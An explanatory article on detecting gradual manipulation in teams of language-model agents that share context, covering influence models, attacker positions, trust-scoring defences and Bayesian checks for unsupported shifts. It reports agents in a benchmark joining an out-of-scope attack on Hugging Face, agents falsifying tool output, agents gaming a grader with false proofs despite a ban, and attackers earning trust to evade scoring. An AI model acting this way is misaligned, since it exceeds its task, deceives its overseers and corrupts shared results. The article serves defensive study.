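# Detecting gradual manipulation in teams of language-model agents that share their reasoning

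## What is gradual manipulation in a team of AI agents?

Gradual manipulation is deliberate influence on a team of AI agents through many small steps, none of which looks wrong on its own. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often with tools and a memory. Agents in a team divide up the work, and each reads the others' conclusions and builds on them, so anyone who can influence one agent may be able to influence the rest through it.

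### How agents work together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as input, so a message from another agent enters the model in much the same way as a web page or a database record. Under the framework's definition, a system is multi-agent once one agent can affect what another does or knows. Two copies of the same model count as two agents because each has its own context.

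In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Each transfer is called a handoff, and the last agent may never see the documents that the first one read. In a group discussion, every agent writes an answer, reads its neighbours' answers and writes again, and each such cycle is called a round. The topology, meaning the pattern of who reads whom, may be a star with a coordinator in the middle or a group in which everyone reads everyone. On a shared board, agents can post notes and read them at any time. With stored memory, an agent can retrieve a summary that another agent wrote a month earlier, without the doubts that surrounded it. The messages, notes and memory that several agents read and build on are called their shared context.

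Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that few of them deliberately connect agents with one another. Coding tools are an exception because they launch worker agents for sub-tasks. Agents that serve different employees can also interact without anyone planning it, through the documents, calendars and code that the employees share.

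Each agent leaves its own log, which may include the text it received, its actions and its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Reid and colleagues count this scattering as a risk factor because the full history of a decision may not appear in any single log. An investigator who opens the last agent's log may find a sensible conclusion drawn from a sensible input, while the step at which the input went wrong is in a different log. Even collecting every log may not be enough, because an agent can interpret a message in a way that it never writes down. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same gap in the screens where people approve agents' actions, which show each agent's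 tool use separately, with no combined view. The paper's catalogue of threats was partly produced by a generative model and checked by experts, so it is more useful as a list of what could happen than as evidence of what does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers wrote after six days at the company, reports that about 1,200 agents found they could leave notes for one another on a shared software server. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

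The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Many other agents were in the same position. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon assigned work to one another and changed plans together. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, according to METR. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

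Accounts of that line differ. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, an article by Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, presents it as a message between agents. METR prints it as one agent's reasoning, and SC Media, reporting on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also quotes it as an agent's "thinking". If the line was reasoning, a monitor (a program or model that reads agents' traces, messages or actions and raises alarms) would have missed it by reading only the board.

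Loyalty to peers seems to have been one motive among several. METR had a model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in how the benchmark scored its tasks, 25 with an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 with a wish to help peers or the collective. METR did not inspect the tags in detail, and the agents may have had motives that they did not write down.

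OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the impossible tasks, to models that persisted over very long runs, and to messages that drew other agents away from their goals. No outside manipulator was involved. OpenAI also argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it trains its models to use an official collaboration tool. The incident is relevant here because it involved a shared context at large scale and was hard to reconstruct. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some communication had run through other channels.

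### What makes manipulation gradual

In an invented example, a manufacturer asks five agents how likely it is that a new supplier of brake parts is safe to rely on. One agent reads the supplier's accounts, one the inspection reports, one the news and one the certificates, and the fifth drafts the recommendation. The file goes round the group twice, and at each of the ten handoffs an agent passes on a summary and an updated probability.

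The team's estimate starts at 20% because the supplier failed an inspection in the spring and filed its accounts late. After two handoffs, the agents are calling the failed inspection "an inspection with findings". In later summaries, they first call the findings minor and then add that the supplier is dealing with them. By the second round, one agent cites the other agents' growing confidence as a reason for its own. The estimate ends at 80%, an average rise of six percentage points per handoff, although nobody has received a new document since the first estimate. The manufacturer signs the contract.

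Each agent that raised its estimate made an unsupported shift, meaning a change in its conclusion that the evidence it had received did not justify. The team's drift is the change from 20% to 80%. Drift means any accumulated departure from a fixed reference, whatever the cause. The case counts as gradual manipulation only if somebody steered the summaries towards that result.

An attack that uses a single injected command, by contrast, hides an instruction in a document, such as an order to rate the supplier as safe, and the agent that reads the document obeys. An investigator who finds that instruction has found the attack. The supplier file contains no such instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would pass all of its summaries.

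An experiment by Laurmaa suggests that overt pressure may even be the weaker method. He placed one real agent among ten scripted teammates and forbade it to open a folder that its task required. The agent broke the rule in 9 to 17% of runs when teammates argued for breaking it, and in 33% when they didn't. In the main experiment, teammates first accepted the rule and then reported that they had changed their minds, without asking the agent for anything. Violations rose from 44% of runs with no such reversals to 98% with eight. In this scenario, a filter for explicit pressure would most easily catch the open arguments, which failed to increase violations. Laurmaa tested only this one scenario, which he had tuned so that the agent started undecided, and his employer sells a product for controlling agents.

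Honest errors can spread along the same routes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks an office assistant for a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate but incomplete note. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They also describe a slower failure, in which agents keep adapting to one another until their common facts and terms no longer match reality, without any original mistake. Careless summarising could have moved the supplier from 20% to 80% in this way. The messages might then match those of a deliberate campaign word for word, so a detector that reads them can at best find the unsupported shift. An investigator would need other evidence to establish whether anyone intended it.

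Legitimate persuasion can move a team just as far. If the supplier had passed a second, stricter inspection, a jump to 80% in one handoff might have been correct. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to identify manipulation without checking the evidence behind it.

Selecting evidence is harder to classify. Suppose a manipulator gives the agents only true documents that favour one conclusion and withholds the rest. Each agent then changes its estimate by an amount that its evidence justifies, but the team still reaches the wrong answer. This is manipulation by any ordinary standard, even though no agent has made an unsupported shift. A check on the agents' reasoning would find nothing wrong, because the problem is the documents they never received.

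### Where a manipulator can stand

A manipulator with no access to the team can still write something that one of its agents will read, such as a web page, a review or a company brochure. In the supplier case, the obvious candidate is the supplier, which has a motive and writes much of the material about itself. The agent that reads the material works as its designers intended, but passes the slant on to the team. The source may still be available to inspect, and good provenance (the record of where a claim came from and which agents have repeated it) makes it possible to trace the claim back to that source. Without that record, the source quickly becomes hard to trace, because later agents tend to cite the summary they read instead of the original page.

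A manipulator may gain control of one agent through its instructions, model or memory. This is a stronger position than controlling a web page, because the agent takes part in every round and can adjust what it writes to the others' replies. Identity checks do not help, because the agent is a member of the team. Its reasoning trace may be as misleading as its messages. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can also misjudge who belongs to its team. If a supplier answers questions through its own agent, that agent joins the buyer's system, although the buyer does not govern it and may not know it is there.

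The third position is the channel between agents. Someone who controls it can add, change, withhold or reorder messages even if every agent is honest. On a shared board, that includes posting under another agent's name. Stored memory can be tampered with in the same ways, but the agent may read the altered note weeks later. If the sender and receiver both keep reliable logs, comparing them can reveal a changed message.

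The Hugging Face board had this weakness even without an attacker, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages, and found one agent that acted on a signature apparently without verifying it. Even when agents use signatures carefully, these confirm only who sent a message and that nobody altered it. A compromised agent can still sign its own messages, and an honest agent will sign a summary of a slanted source.

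### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flags every case detects every attack.

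Attacks are likely to be rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than people can follow up. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 supplier assessments contain an attack. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags nine of the ten attacks and about 50 of the 990 harmless assessments, so fewer than one in six alarms is genuine. METR's automated searches produced both false alarms and missed cases. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Another search, for agents that had falsified the recorded output of their tools, found 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the researchers identified by other means.

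Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every attack scores above every harmless case. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

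The AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 5% of harmless cases score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.95, but an operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1% must set the threshold above all the attacks and will catch none of them.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the manipulator gets the intended result. It measures the team together with its defences. Experimenters have to define the intended result, which for the supplier could be a final estimate above 50% or a signed contract. They also need to know how often the same result occurs without an attack. In Laurmaa's main experiment, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate had reversed and in 98% after eight reversals, so the reversals account for 54 percentage points.

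Attacks can succeed often despite a high detection rate if the alarms come late. For gradual manipulation, it is therefore useful to know at which handoff the detector raised its alarm. An alarm at the third handoff and one after the tenth count equally towards the detection rate, but the manufacturer still has time to reread the inspection report at the third and may already have signed after the tenth.

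## How does one agent's shift reach the others?

An agent's shift moves its teammates further when they give more weight to what it writes relative to their own view of the case. Social scientists have long studied this process in groups of people, and researchers have now applied a model from that work to teams of language-model agents.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990. It treats each agent's opinion as a number, such as the probability that the brake-parts supplier is safe. In every round, an agent averages the opinions it can see and then moves part of the way back towards the opinion it started with:

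x(t+1) = ΛWx(t) + (I − Λ)x(0)

x(t) is the list of all the agents' opinions after round t, and x(0) is the list of their opinions before anyone has read a message. W is a table of weights in which each agent's row shows how it divides its attention among the team, including itself. Each row adds up to 1. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with each agent's openness on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Openness runs from 0, for an agent that never leaves its starting opinion, to 1, for an agent that gives its starting opinion no separate weight. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so I − Λ gives the weight each agent puts on its starting opinion. Each agent's new opinion is its openness times the weighted average of the team's current opinions, plus (1 − openness) times its starting opinion.

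Suppose one agent holds the opinion 1 and never moves, while a second agent starts at 0 and gives equal weight to itself and the other. If the second agent's openness is 0.6, it averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5 in the first round and moves to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In the second round, it averages 0.30 and 1 to get 0.65 and moves to 0.39. It eventually settles near 0.43, where the pull of its teammate balances the pull of its own starting opinion. If its openness is 1, it moves to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1.

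A third agent that starts at 0 and reads only the second, with the same weights and an openness of 0.6, settles near 0.18. A fourth agent further along the chain would settle near 0.08. If every agent after the first has an openness of 1, they all end at 1, however long the chain is. Whether the influence fades or reaches the whole team at full strength therefore depends on whether the agents keep returning to a view of their own.

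The equation has no term for whether an agent's position is true. An agent that never changes its position has an openness of 0, whether it is an honest agent that has read the failed inspection or a manipulator maintaining a lie.

### Testing the model on language-model agents

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested the model on agents built from six language models. Their version of the model separates an agent's attachment to its starting opinion from its reluctance to change its current one, but it reduces to the formula above.

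Teams of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. Each agent first answered alone, then read its neighbours' messages and revised its answer over ten rounds, each time reporting a probability for every option. The attacker had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the formula's weights afterwards; the agents did not use the formula themselves. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the reported opinions that the formula accounts for. Across the models and tasks, R² was between 0.85 and 0.98. When they fitted the formula to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. This prediction test is probably easier than it sounds, because Abedini and colleagues note that teams usually settle in fewer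 than ten rounds, and an opinion that has stopped changing is easy to predict. The opinions are also the agents' own reports, which may not match what drives their answers.

The model also predicts where an attacker can do the most damage. For example, in a team of six, five honest agents might start at 0 with an openness of 0.6, while the attacker stays at 1. Each honest agent gives half its weight to its own current opinion and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. By Abedini and colleagues' formulas, the honest agents settle at an average of about 0.43 if the attacker is the hub of a star, about 0.13 if the group is fully connected, and about 0.05 if the attacker is one of the star's outer agents.

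The order was the same in the experiments with six agents. An attacker at the hub turned honest agents from a correct answer to a wrong one in 65% of cases, against 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from an outer position. Abedini and colleagues counted only questions that all the honest agents eventually answered correctly when no attacker was present, so ordinary mistakes should explain little of these figures. However, the attacker argued openly for one wrong answer from the start, so the results are better evidence of which routes a gradual manipulator could use than of how well gradual manipulation would work.

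An agent that rarely changes its answer can influence the others even when there is no attack. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed images of crops. Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet its reasoning led one of the other models to change its verdict 324 times.

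### A defence based on trust

Abedini and colleagues use the formula to derive three ways to protect a team: adding honest agents, making them harder to persuade, and reducing the weight they give to the attacker. Increasing the team from four to eight agents generally lowered the attack success rate, although an attacker at the hub kept much of its advantage. Agents that are harder to persuade may also resist good arguments, so the team could lose useful corrections. In the two-model debates in *CRAwDAD* (2025), when the models disagreed at first, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it spoiled right ones.

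The researchers therefore concentrate on the weights. The system's owner occasionally gives the agents questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent writes before reading the others'. The owner attaches a trust score to each agent's messages, and the other agents are told to follow the most trusted opinion over a simple majority. The scores can come from a warm-up of ten questions and then stay fixed, or the owner can keep updating them on a random fifth of the later questions.

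The attack success rates below are averages over both tasks and all topologies. "Adaptive" means the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly to gain trust.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and updates, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
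| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up protected all five models against an ordinary attacker, which did not try to earn trust. Against the adaptive attacker, which did, the warm-up was worse than no defence because it left the other agents with instructions to believe the attacker. Continued updates reversed much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than they had against the ordinary attacker with no defence.

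A gradual manipulator might escape this scoring altogether. The owner marks only first answers, so an agent that starts with the right answer and then argues its teammates out of it would keep a high score. This is an inference from the design, and Abedini and colleagues did not test such an agent. They do point out that an attacker may care only about particular decisions that the known-answer questions never cover. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini describes a provider that configures its agent to steer a shared decision to the provider's advantage. In the brake-parts case, a supplier's agent could be accurate about every supplier except the one that runs it.

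### A chain in which influence fades

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, traced the effect of a slanted set of real comments through chains of three agents. Their material came from the 2025 campaigns to recall 31 Taiwanese legislators and one mayor. For each case, every agent read the same official evidence, drawn from Wikipedia and 7,108 Facebook posts on the officials' pages. It then rated on a seven-point scale whether voters should recall the official, and passed its stance, its confidence and a short reason to the next agent. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour).

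In the main experiment, only the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of which supported recall. The researchers arranged GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders, and also tested three chains that each used a single model. They compared each chain with a clean run, which repeated the task without the suspect material.

The comments moved the first agent's stance by +0.171 on average, about half a step on the seven-point scale. The second agent's stance moved by +0.105 and the third's by +0.078, so 54% of the shift had disappeared after two handoffs. The first agent's shift was +0.28 for Claude, +0.17 for GPT, and +0.07 for Gemini. Claude's shift was enough to turn its average verdict from against recall to in favour. The Gemini result could be chance.

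A mirrored set of comments against recall shifted the three agents by −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047. These shifts also faded, but they started smaller, and the effect on the first agent was not statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues had filtered the second set of comments more strictly than the first, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared.

#### What later agents did with an inherited stance

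Hsu and colleagues also recorded what each model concluded from the official evidence alone. In 366 of the 576 handoffs in the main experiment, the incoming stance differed from the receiving model's own reading. The receiver changed the stance in 42% of those cases, and the average receiver moved 24% of the way back towards its own reading. The correction grew with the disagreement, from 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart to 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. The researchers call this re-anchoring, meaning that an agent moves back towards what its own evidence implies. A pull towards a neutral midpoint would explain the pattern less well.

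In the other 58% of these handoffs, the receiver repeated a stance that did not match its own reading. It did so more often when the sender was a copy of the same model (76%) than when it was a different model (53%). The average later shift was also smaller in mixed chains (+0.079) than in single-model chains (+0.116), but with only 32 cases, this difference could be chance.

The task's wording may have helped the receivers resist. Every relayed message came with a note that it was "for reference only" and an instruction to judge from the evidence. Hsu and colleagues did not test a chain without this wording, so some of the fading may depend on it.

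#### Access to the source and the form of the handoff

When every agent could read the comments, the later agents' shifts were 0.032 larger on average than when only the first could. They were still smaller than the first agent's shift, so repeated access sustained the influence without making it grow. Showing the first agent fifty comments produced a smaller shift than showing it ten, and showing it a hundred made no detectable difference. The tone of the comments mattered more than their number, as ten extreme comments moved the agent by +0.205 and ten mild ones by +0.104.

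What the agents passed on made a larger difference. Hsu and colleagues measured drift in this test from each model's own evidence-only stance, because they had no matching clean runs. The later agents drifted by +0.097 when they received the stance, the confidence and the reason, by +0.021 without the reason, and by +0.067 with the reason but no numbers. The reason therefore accounted for most of the influence, but the experiment did not separate the effects of an argument, slanted wording or a plain statement of the conclusion, any of which a reason can contain. A team could drop the reasons from its handoffs, but it would lose useful information and leave reviewers with less to check.

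#### How little the comments showed

Searching the agents' reasons for claims from the comments would have missed most of the influence. Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each reason with the ten comments and look for any specific claim the agent had restated. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons contained one, yet the agents that wrote the other 95.1% still moved by +0.147. In 28 of the 32 cases, their reasons were slightly more negative in tone than those in the clean runs.

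The figure is low partly because the audit was strict. The judge was told to ignore points that an agent could also have drawn from the official evidence, so the audit would have missed cases where the comments led an agent to choose less flattering facts from that evidence. Hsu and colleagues did not have people check the judge's decisions, and they do not claim that the change in tone would work as a detector.

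#### How far the result extends

The influence declined across the three agents, but three are too few to show that it would eventually disappear. The shift at the third agent was still statistically significant. The decline slowed from 39% at the first handoff to 26% at the second, although two handoffs are too few to establish a trend. The study covers one political subject, one language and one topology, with a single run of each setting. Its attacker could not adjust the material to survive a handoff. Whether voters should recall an official has no correct answer, so the study can show that the comments caused a shift but not that they made the team less accurate.

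Hsu and colleagues found that the order of the models made a detectable difference when they compared each chain with the models' evidence-only stances, but not when they compared it with its clean run. They attribute the difference to the way the models relay messages even without the comments. A detector that used the evidence-only stances as its reference could mistake this ordinary behaviour for manipulation.

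### Groups in which influence spreads

Researchers knew well before these experiments that language models give way to social pressure. Hsu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues in which models conformed to stated majorities, and earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which models conformed to users. These benchmarks show that an agent will shift its position under pressure, but they do not track how that shift spreads from one agent to the next.

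Debate experiments come closer to testing how one agent's shift reaches the others. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) measured an adversary's influence by how much the group's accuracy fell and how much the other agents' agreement with the adversary rose over a debate. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that one persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. Giving the adversary retrieved documents, even poor ones, sometimes made its flawed arguments more credible.

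In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated Kraidia and colleagues' approach by having three honest agents and one adversary debate 400 test questions over three rounds. The honest agents' accuracy fell 12.5 percentage points, from 68.9% to 56.4%. This is near the lower end of Kraidia and colleagues' range, if that range is also in percentage points. When Ju and colleagues used an adversary trained for the purpose, accuracy fell to 25.4%, so results with untrained adversaries may understate the danger.

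Debate can make models' answers worse without an adversary. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, accuracy fell during some debates even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers because they favoured agreement. A manipulator in such a group would only have to encourage a shift that the models were already inclined to make.

Google DeepMind observed a different kind of spread in an experiment with 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, the agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and were told not to cheat. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every submission that the automatic grader had accepted. After about an hour they had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to get false proofs past the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the method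 spread through the library and later through messages, and agents used it to get submissions accepted for all 34 remaining problems.

Far fewer agents cheated than this collapse suggests, although their false results took over the shared library. Clark reports that 9% exploited the flaw readily and another 5% did so after hesitating. A further 24% refused and protested or reported the problem, while 62% never noticed it. Many of the unaware agents may have run out of time, because the cheating agents finished the problems so quickly. Some of the agents that hesitated before cheating had seen false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the ban was a bluff. Others gave in after cheating peers repeatedly beat them to a solution.

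The experiment had no manipulator, and its agents were choosing a method rather than judging a factual question. It still shows that the results of a bad decision can spread through a shared record faster than the agents change their minds. In the supplier case, a false summary could reach the final recommendation in the same way, even if most of the agents never believed it.

### Why influence fades in one team and spreads in another

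No experiment described above used the same task to test both a chain where the shift fades and a group where it spreads, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. The measures also differ, since Hsu and colleagues report how far a stance moves on average, while the debate experiments count wrong answers. If an agent is close to changing its answer, a small movement is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the same influence could look modest as an average movement and large as a count of errors.

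**Links to the source.** The best evidence concerns how many agents read the manipulator directly. In a debate, every honest agent may read it, but in Hsu and colleagues' main experiment only the first agent read the comments. Abedini and colleagues found large differences when they changed the attacker's position but kept the team and tasks the same. Ju and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where agents tried to agree on a number. Their adversary was most effective when it was linked to all the other agents, and had no effect when its only link was to one agent at the end of a path.

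The total number of links explains less of an attacker's success. Abedini and colleagues' attacker did twice as well at the hub of a six-agent star, which has five links, as in a fully connected group of six, which has 15. This is probably because the outer agents in the star hear only from the attacker, while honest agents in the fully connected group also hear from one another.

Hsu and colleagues gave every agent the full official evidence, so each could form its own reading of the case. This probably lowered the agents' openness to influence, in terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An agent in a debate may have only its own knowledge to rely on, which is weak support on a hard question. The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that checking for oneself does not always help, because an agent that tried the exploit would have seen the grader accept it and confirmed that cheating worked.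 Researchers could test the importance of evidence directly by repeating the Taiwanese chains and withholding the official documents from the second and third agents.

Simple repetition seems to be a weaker explanation for how a shift spreads. Hsu and colleagues' later agents shifted only slightly more when they could read the comments directly, and adding more comments did not increase the first shift. But comments cannot answer objections, as an adversary in a debate can. Several sources that appear independent may also have more influence than one that repeats itself. In Laurmaa's experiment, for example, the agent broke its rule more often as more teammates reported changing their minds.

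Rounds after the first add little to an agent's shift unless its openness is close to 1. In the worked example with an openness of 0.6, the second agent reaches 0.30 after one round and 0.43 in the end, so a single pass along a chain would reveal about 70% of the eventual shift. The evidence fits this fairly well. Abedini and colleagues' teams settled within ten rounds, and Ju and colleagues' adversary remained effective when they extended their game from 10 rounds to 50. Longer discussion did not allow the honest agents to recover in either case.

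Differences between models and instructions could also explain some of the gap. Hsu and colleagues told agents to judge from the evidence, while Ju and colleagues' debates included a prompt that encouraged consensus. Susceptibility varied about fourfold between Hsu and colleagues' three models, and about fivefold between the models in Abedini and colleagues' test without a defence.

Several features of the supplier team would help a manipulator. The agent that reads the certificates doesn't have the inspection report, so it can't check a summary that describes the findings as minor, and the drafting agent has no documents at all. The written summaries may also influence agents more than the probabilities alone would. If the inference about evidence is right, an influence would fade less in this team than in the Taiwanese chains, where every agent could consult the whole file.

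## What must a detector be able to see?

Agents in a team should change their minds when they learn something, so a detector needs a standard for how much change is reasonable. One standard, from probability theory, is that an agent should change its conclusion only as much as new, independent evidence warrants. Evidence is new if the agent has not already counted it, and independent if it does more than repeat a source the agent has counted.

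### Measuring an unsupported shift

The standard is easiest to apply in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4:1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If three-quarters of safe suppliers pass an inspection and only a quarter of unsafe ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that a supplier is safe. To update on evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to give the new odds.

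The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and using them turns this multiplication into addition. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 20% has −1.39 and 80% has +1.39. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 always adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The same evidence would raise a probability of 20% to 43%, but a probability of 90% only to 96%.

The unsupported shift, U, is the part of a movement that the new evidence does not explain:

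U = L(after) − L(before) − ln(LR)

L(before) and L(after) are the agent's log-odds before and after the change. LR is the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, given everything the agent had already counted. If there is no new evidence, LR is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the whole change is unsupported. U is positive when the agent has moved too far towards the claim and negative when it has moved too far away.

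In practice, LR is the difficult term because a person or a model has to estimate it for each document, and reasonable people may disagree about the estimate.

### Movement that no single step reveals

The team assessing the brake-parts supplier received no new document while its estimate rose from 20% to 80%, so the entire increase of 2.77 in log-odds was unsupported. Spread evenly over the ten handoffs, the increase is 0.277 per step, and the estimate moves from 20% to 25%, 30%, 36%, 43%, 50%, 57%, 64%, 70%, 75% and 80%. No step is larger than seven percentage points, so an alarm that triggers when the estimate changes by ten points in a single step never sounds.

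The same alarm would sound for an honest team. If safe suppliers pass a strict second inspection sixteen times as often as unsafe ones, a pass justifies moving from 20% to 80% in one handoff, and U is 0. The alarm would also miss an unjustified jump from 90% to 99%, which is only nine points but would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to justify.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because small steps can be legitimate. A step of 0.277 in log-odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.32, which genuine but minor news, such as the appointment of a new quality manager, might justify. Someone reviewing one handoff could reasonably let it pass, but ten such steps in the same direction multiply the odds by about 16. A detector therefore has to keep the team's original estimate and measure the total movement from it, for example with a running total.

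### The evidence behind each change

A detector must also link each change to what the agent read just before it, and then to the document that information came from. It can't rely on the honesty of the agent that passed the information on. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), models refused direct requests to lie or deceive, but an agent relayed false information to others when a malicious person presented it as fact.

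The supplier file has a similar weakness. An agent that reads "the supplier is dealing with the findings" may be right to raise its estimate if it has good reason to trust the teammate who wrote this. The change looks reasonable if the detector considers only the message, but the inspection report mentions no repairs and so doesn't support it. A teammate's message justifies a change only to the extent that it reflects evidence that hasn't already been counted, so the detector has to calculate LR from the original documents wherever it can.

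### Hidden common sources

Suppose the team starts again at odds of 1:4 and one agent finds a news article in the supplier's favour, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Counted once, the article raises the odds to 3:4, or 43%. Two other agents then repeat the article's claim in their own words without naming it. If the drafting agent treats the three messages as separate findings, it multiplies the odds by 3 three times and reaches 27:4, or 87%. No evidence supports the extra 2.20 in log-odds. But every message describes the article accurately, so a detector that checks the messages one at a time would find nothing wrong.

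Agents can also cite different pages that have the same origin. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes an investigation into paid services that posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice. Three agents could each find a different one of these articles and cite it honestly, so a list of the pages they read would suggest three sources. The paper also notes that agents publish content that other agents later find through search. A team could therefore find its own mistake repeated online and take it for outside confirmation.

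Discarding every repetition would be wrong too. Three inspectors who examined the factory separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would justify the full 87%. An agent that checked the article against the supplier's accounts before repeating it would add some evidence, but less than a separate inspection would. The detector therefore has to estimate how much evidence each repetition adds, which depends on what the agent did before repeating the claim.

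### Reversals that happen together

Several agents may change sides at about the same time. If four agents each independently reversed their view in 5% of rounds, all four would reverse in the same round only about once in 160,000 rounds. A detector that follows each agent separately would register four ordinary changes of mind and miss that they happened together.

Such a coincidence may have a harmless explanation. All four agents may have read the same new inspection report, or they may be copies of one model that react to a message in the same way. To tell these cases apart, the detector needs to know when each agent changed its view and what it had just read. If four reversals follow one teammate's message and no new document, they deserve no more weight than that message. Agents may still give them a lot of weight, as the agent in Laurmaa's experiment did.

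### True facts, misleading selection

A manipulator can mislead a team without making a false statement or repeating a source. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that colluding agents could usually lead other models to a false conclusion by showing them only true statements. Reviewers who relied on those models' reports usually accepted the conclusion too.

An example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the supplier file should contain six independent documents. Three are twice as likely to exist if the supplier is safe, and three are twice as likely to exist if it is unsafe. The six cancel out, leaving the estimated probability that the supplier is safe at 20%. An agent that receives only the three favourable documents multiplies its odds by 8 and reaches 67%, even though U is 0 at every step.

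The result changes if the agent considers how the documents reached it. If nearly every supplier could find three favourable documents to send, an unsafe supplier is almost as likely to send them as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the estimate should barely change. A detector can make this correction only if it can see who chose the documents and what else was available, and the documents may not include either piece of information.

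Hu and colleagues suggest several ways to detect such attacks but did not test them. One is to track the probability a model assigns to the false conclusion as evidence accumulates and look for sudden jumps, because they expect normal updates to be gradual. With gradual manipulation, this method could flag the wrong team, because the manipulated supplier team's estimates move smoothly while an honest team's jump after a decisive inspection. Someone must also specify the possible conclusions in advance, which is easier for a yes-or-no question than for an open-ended report.

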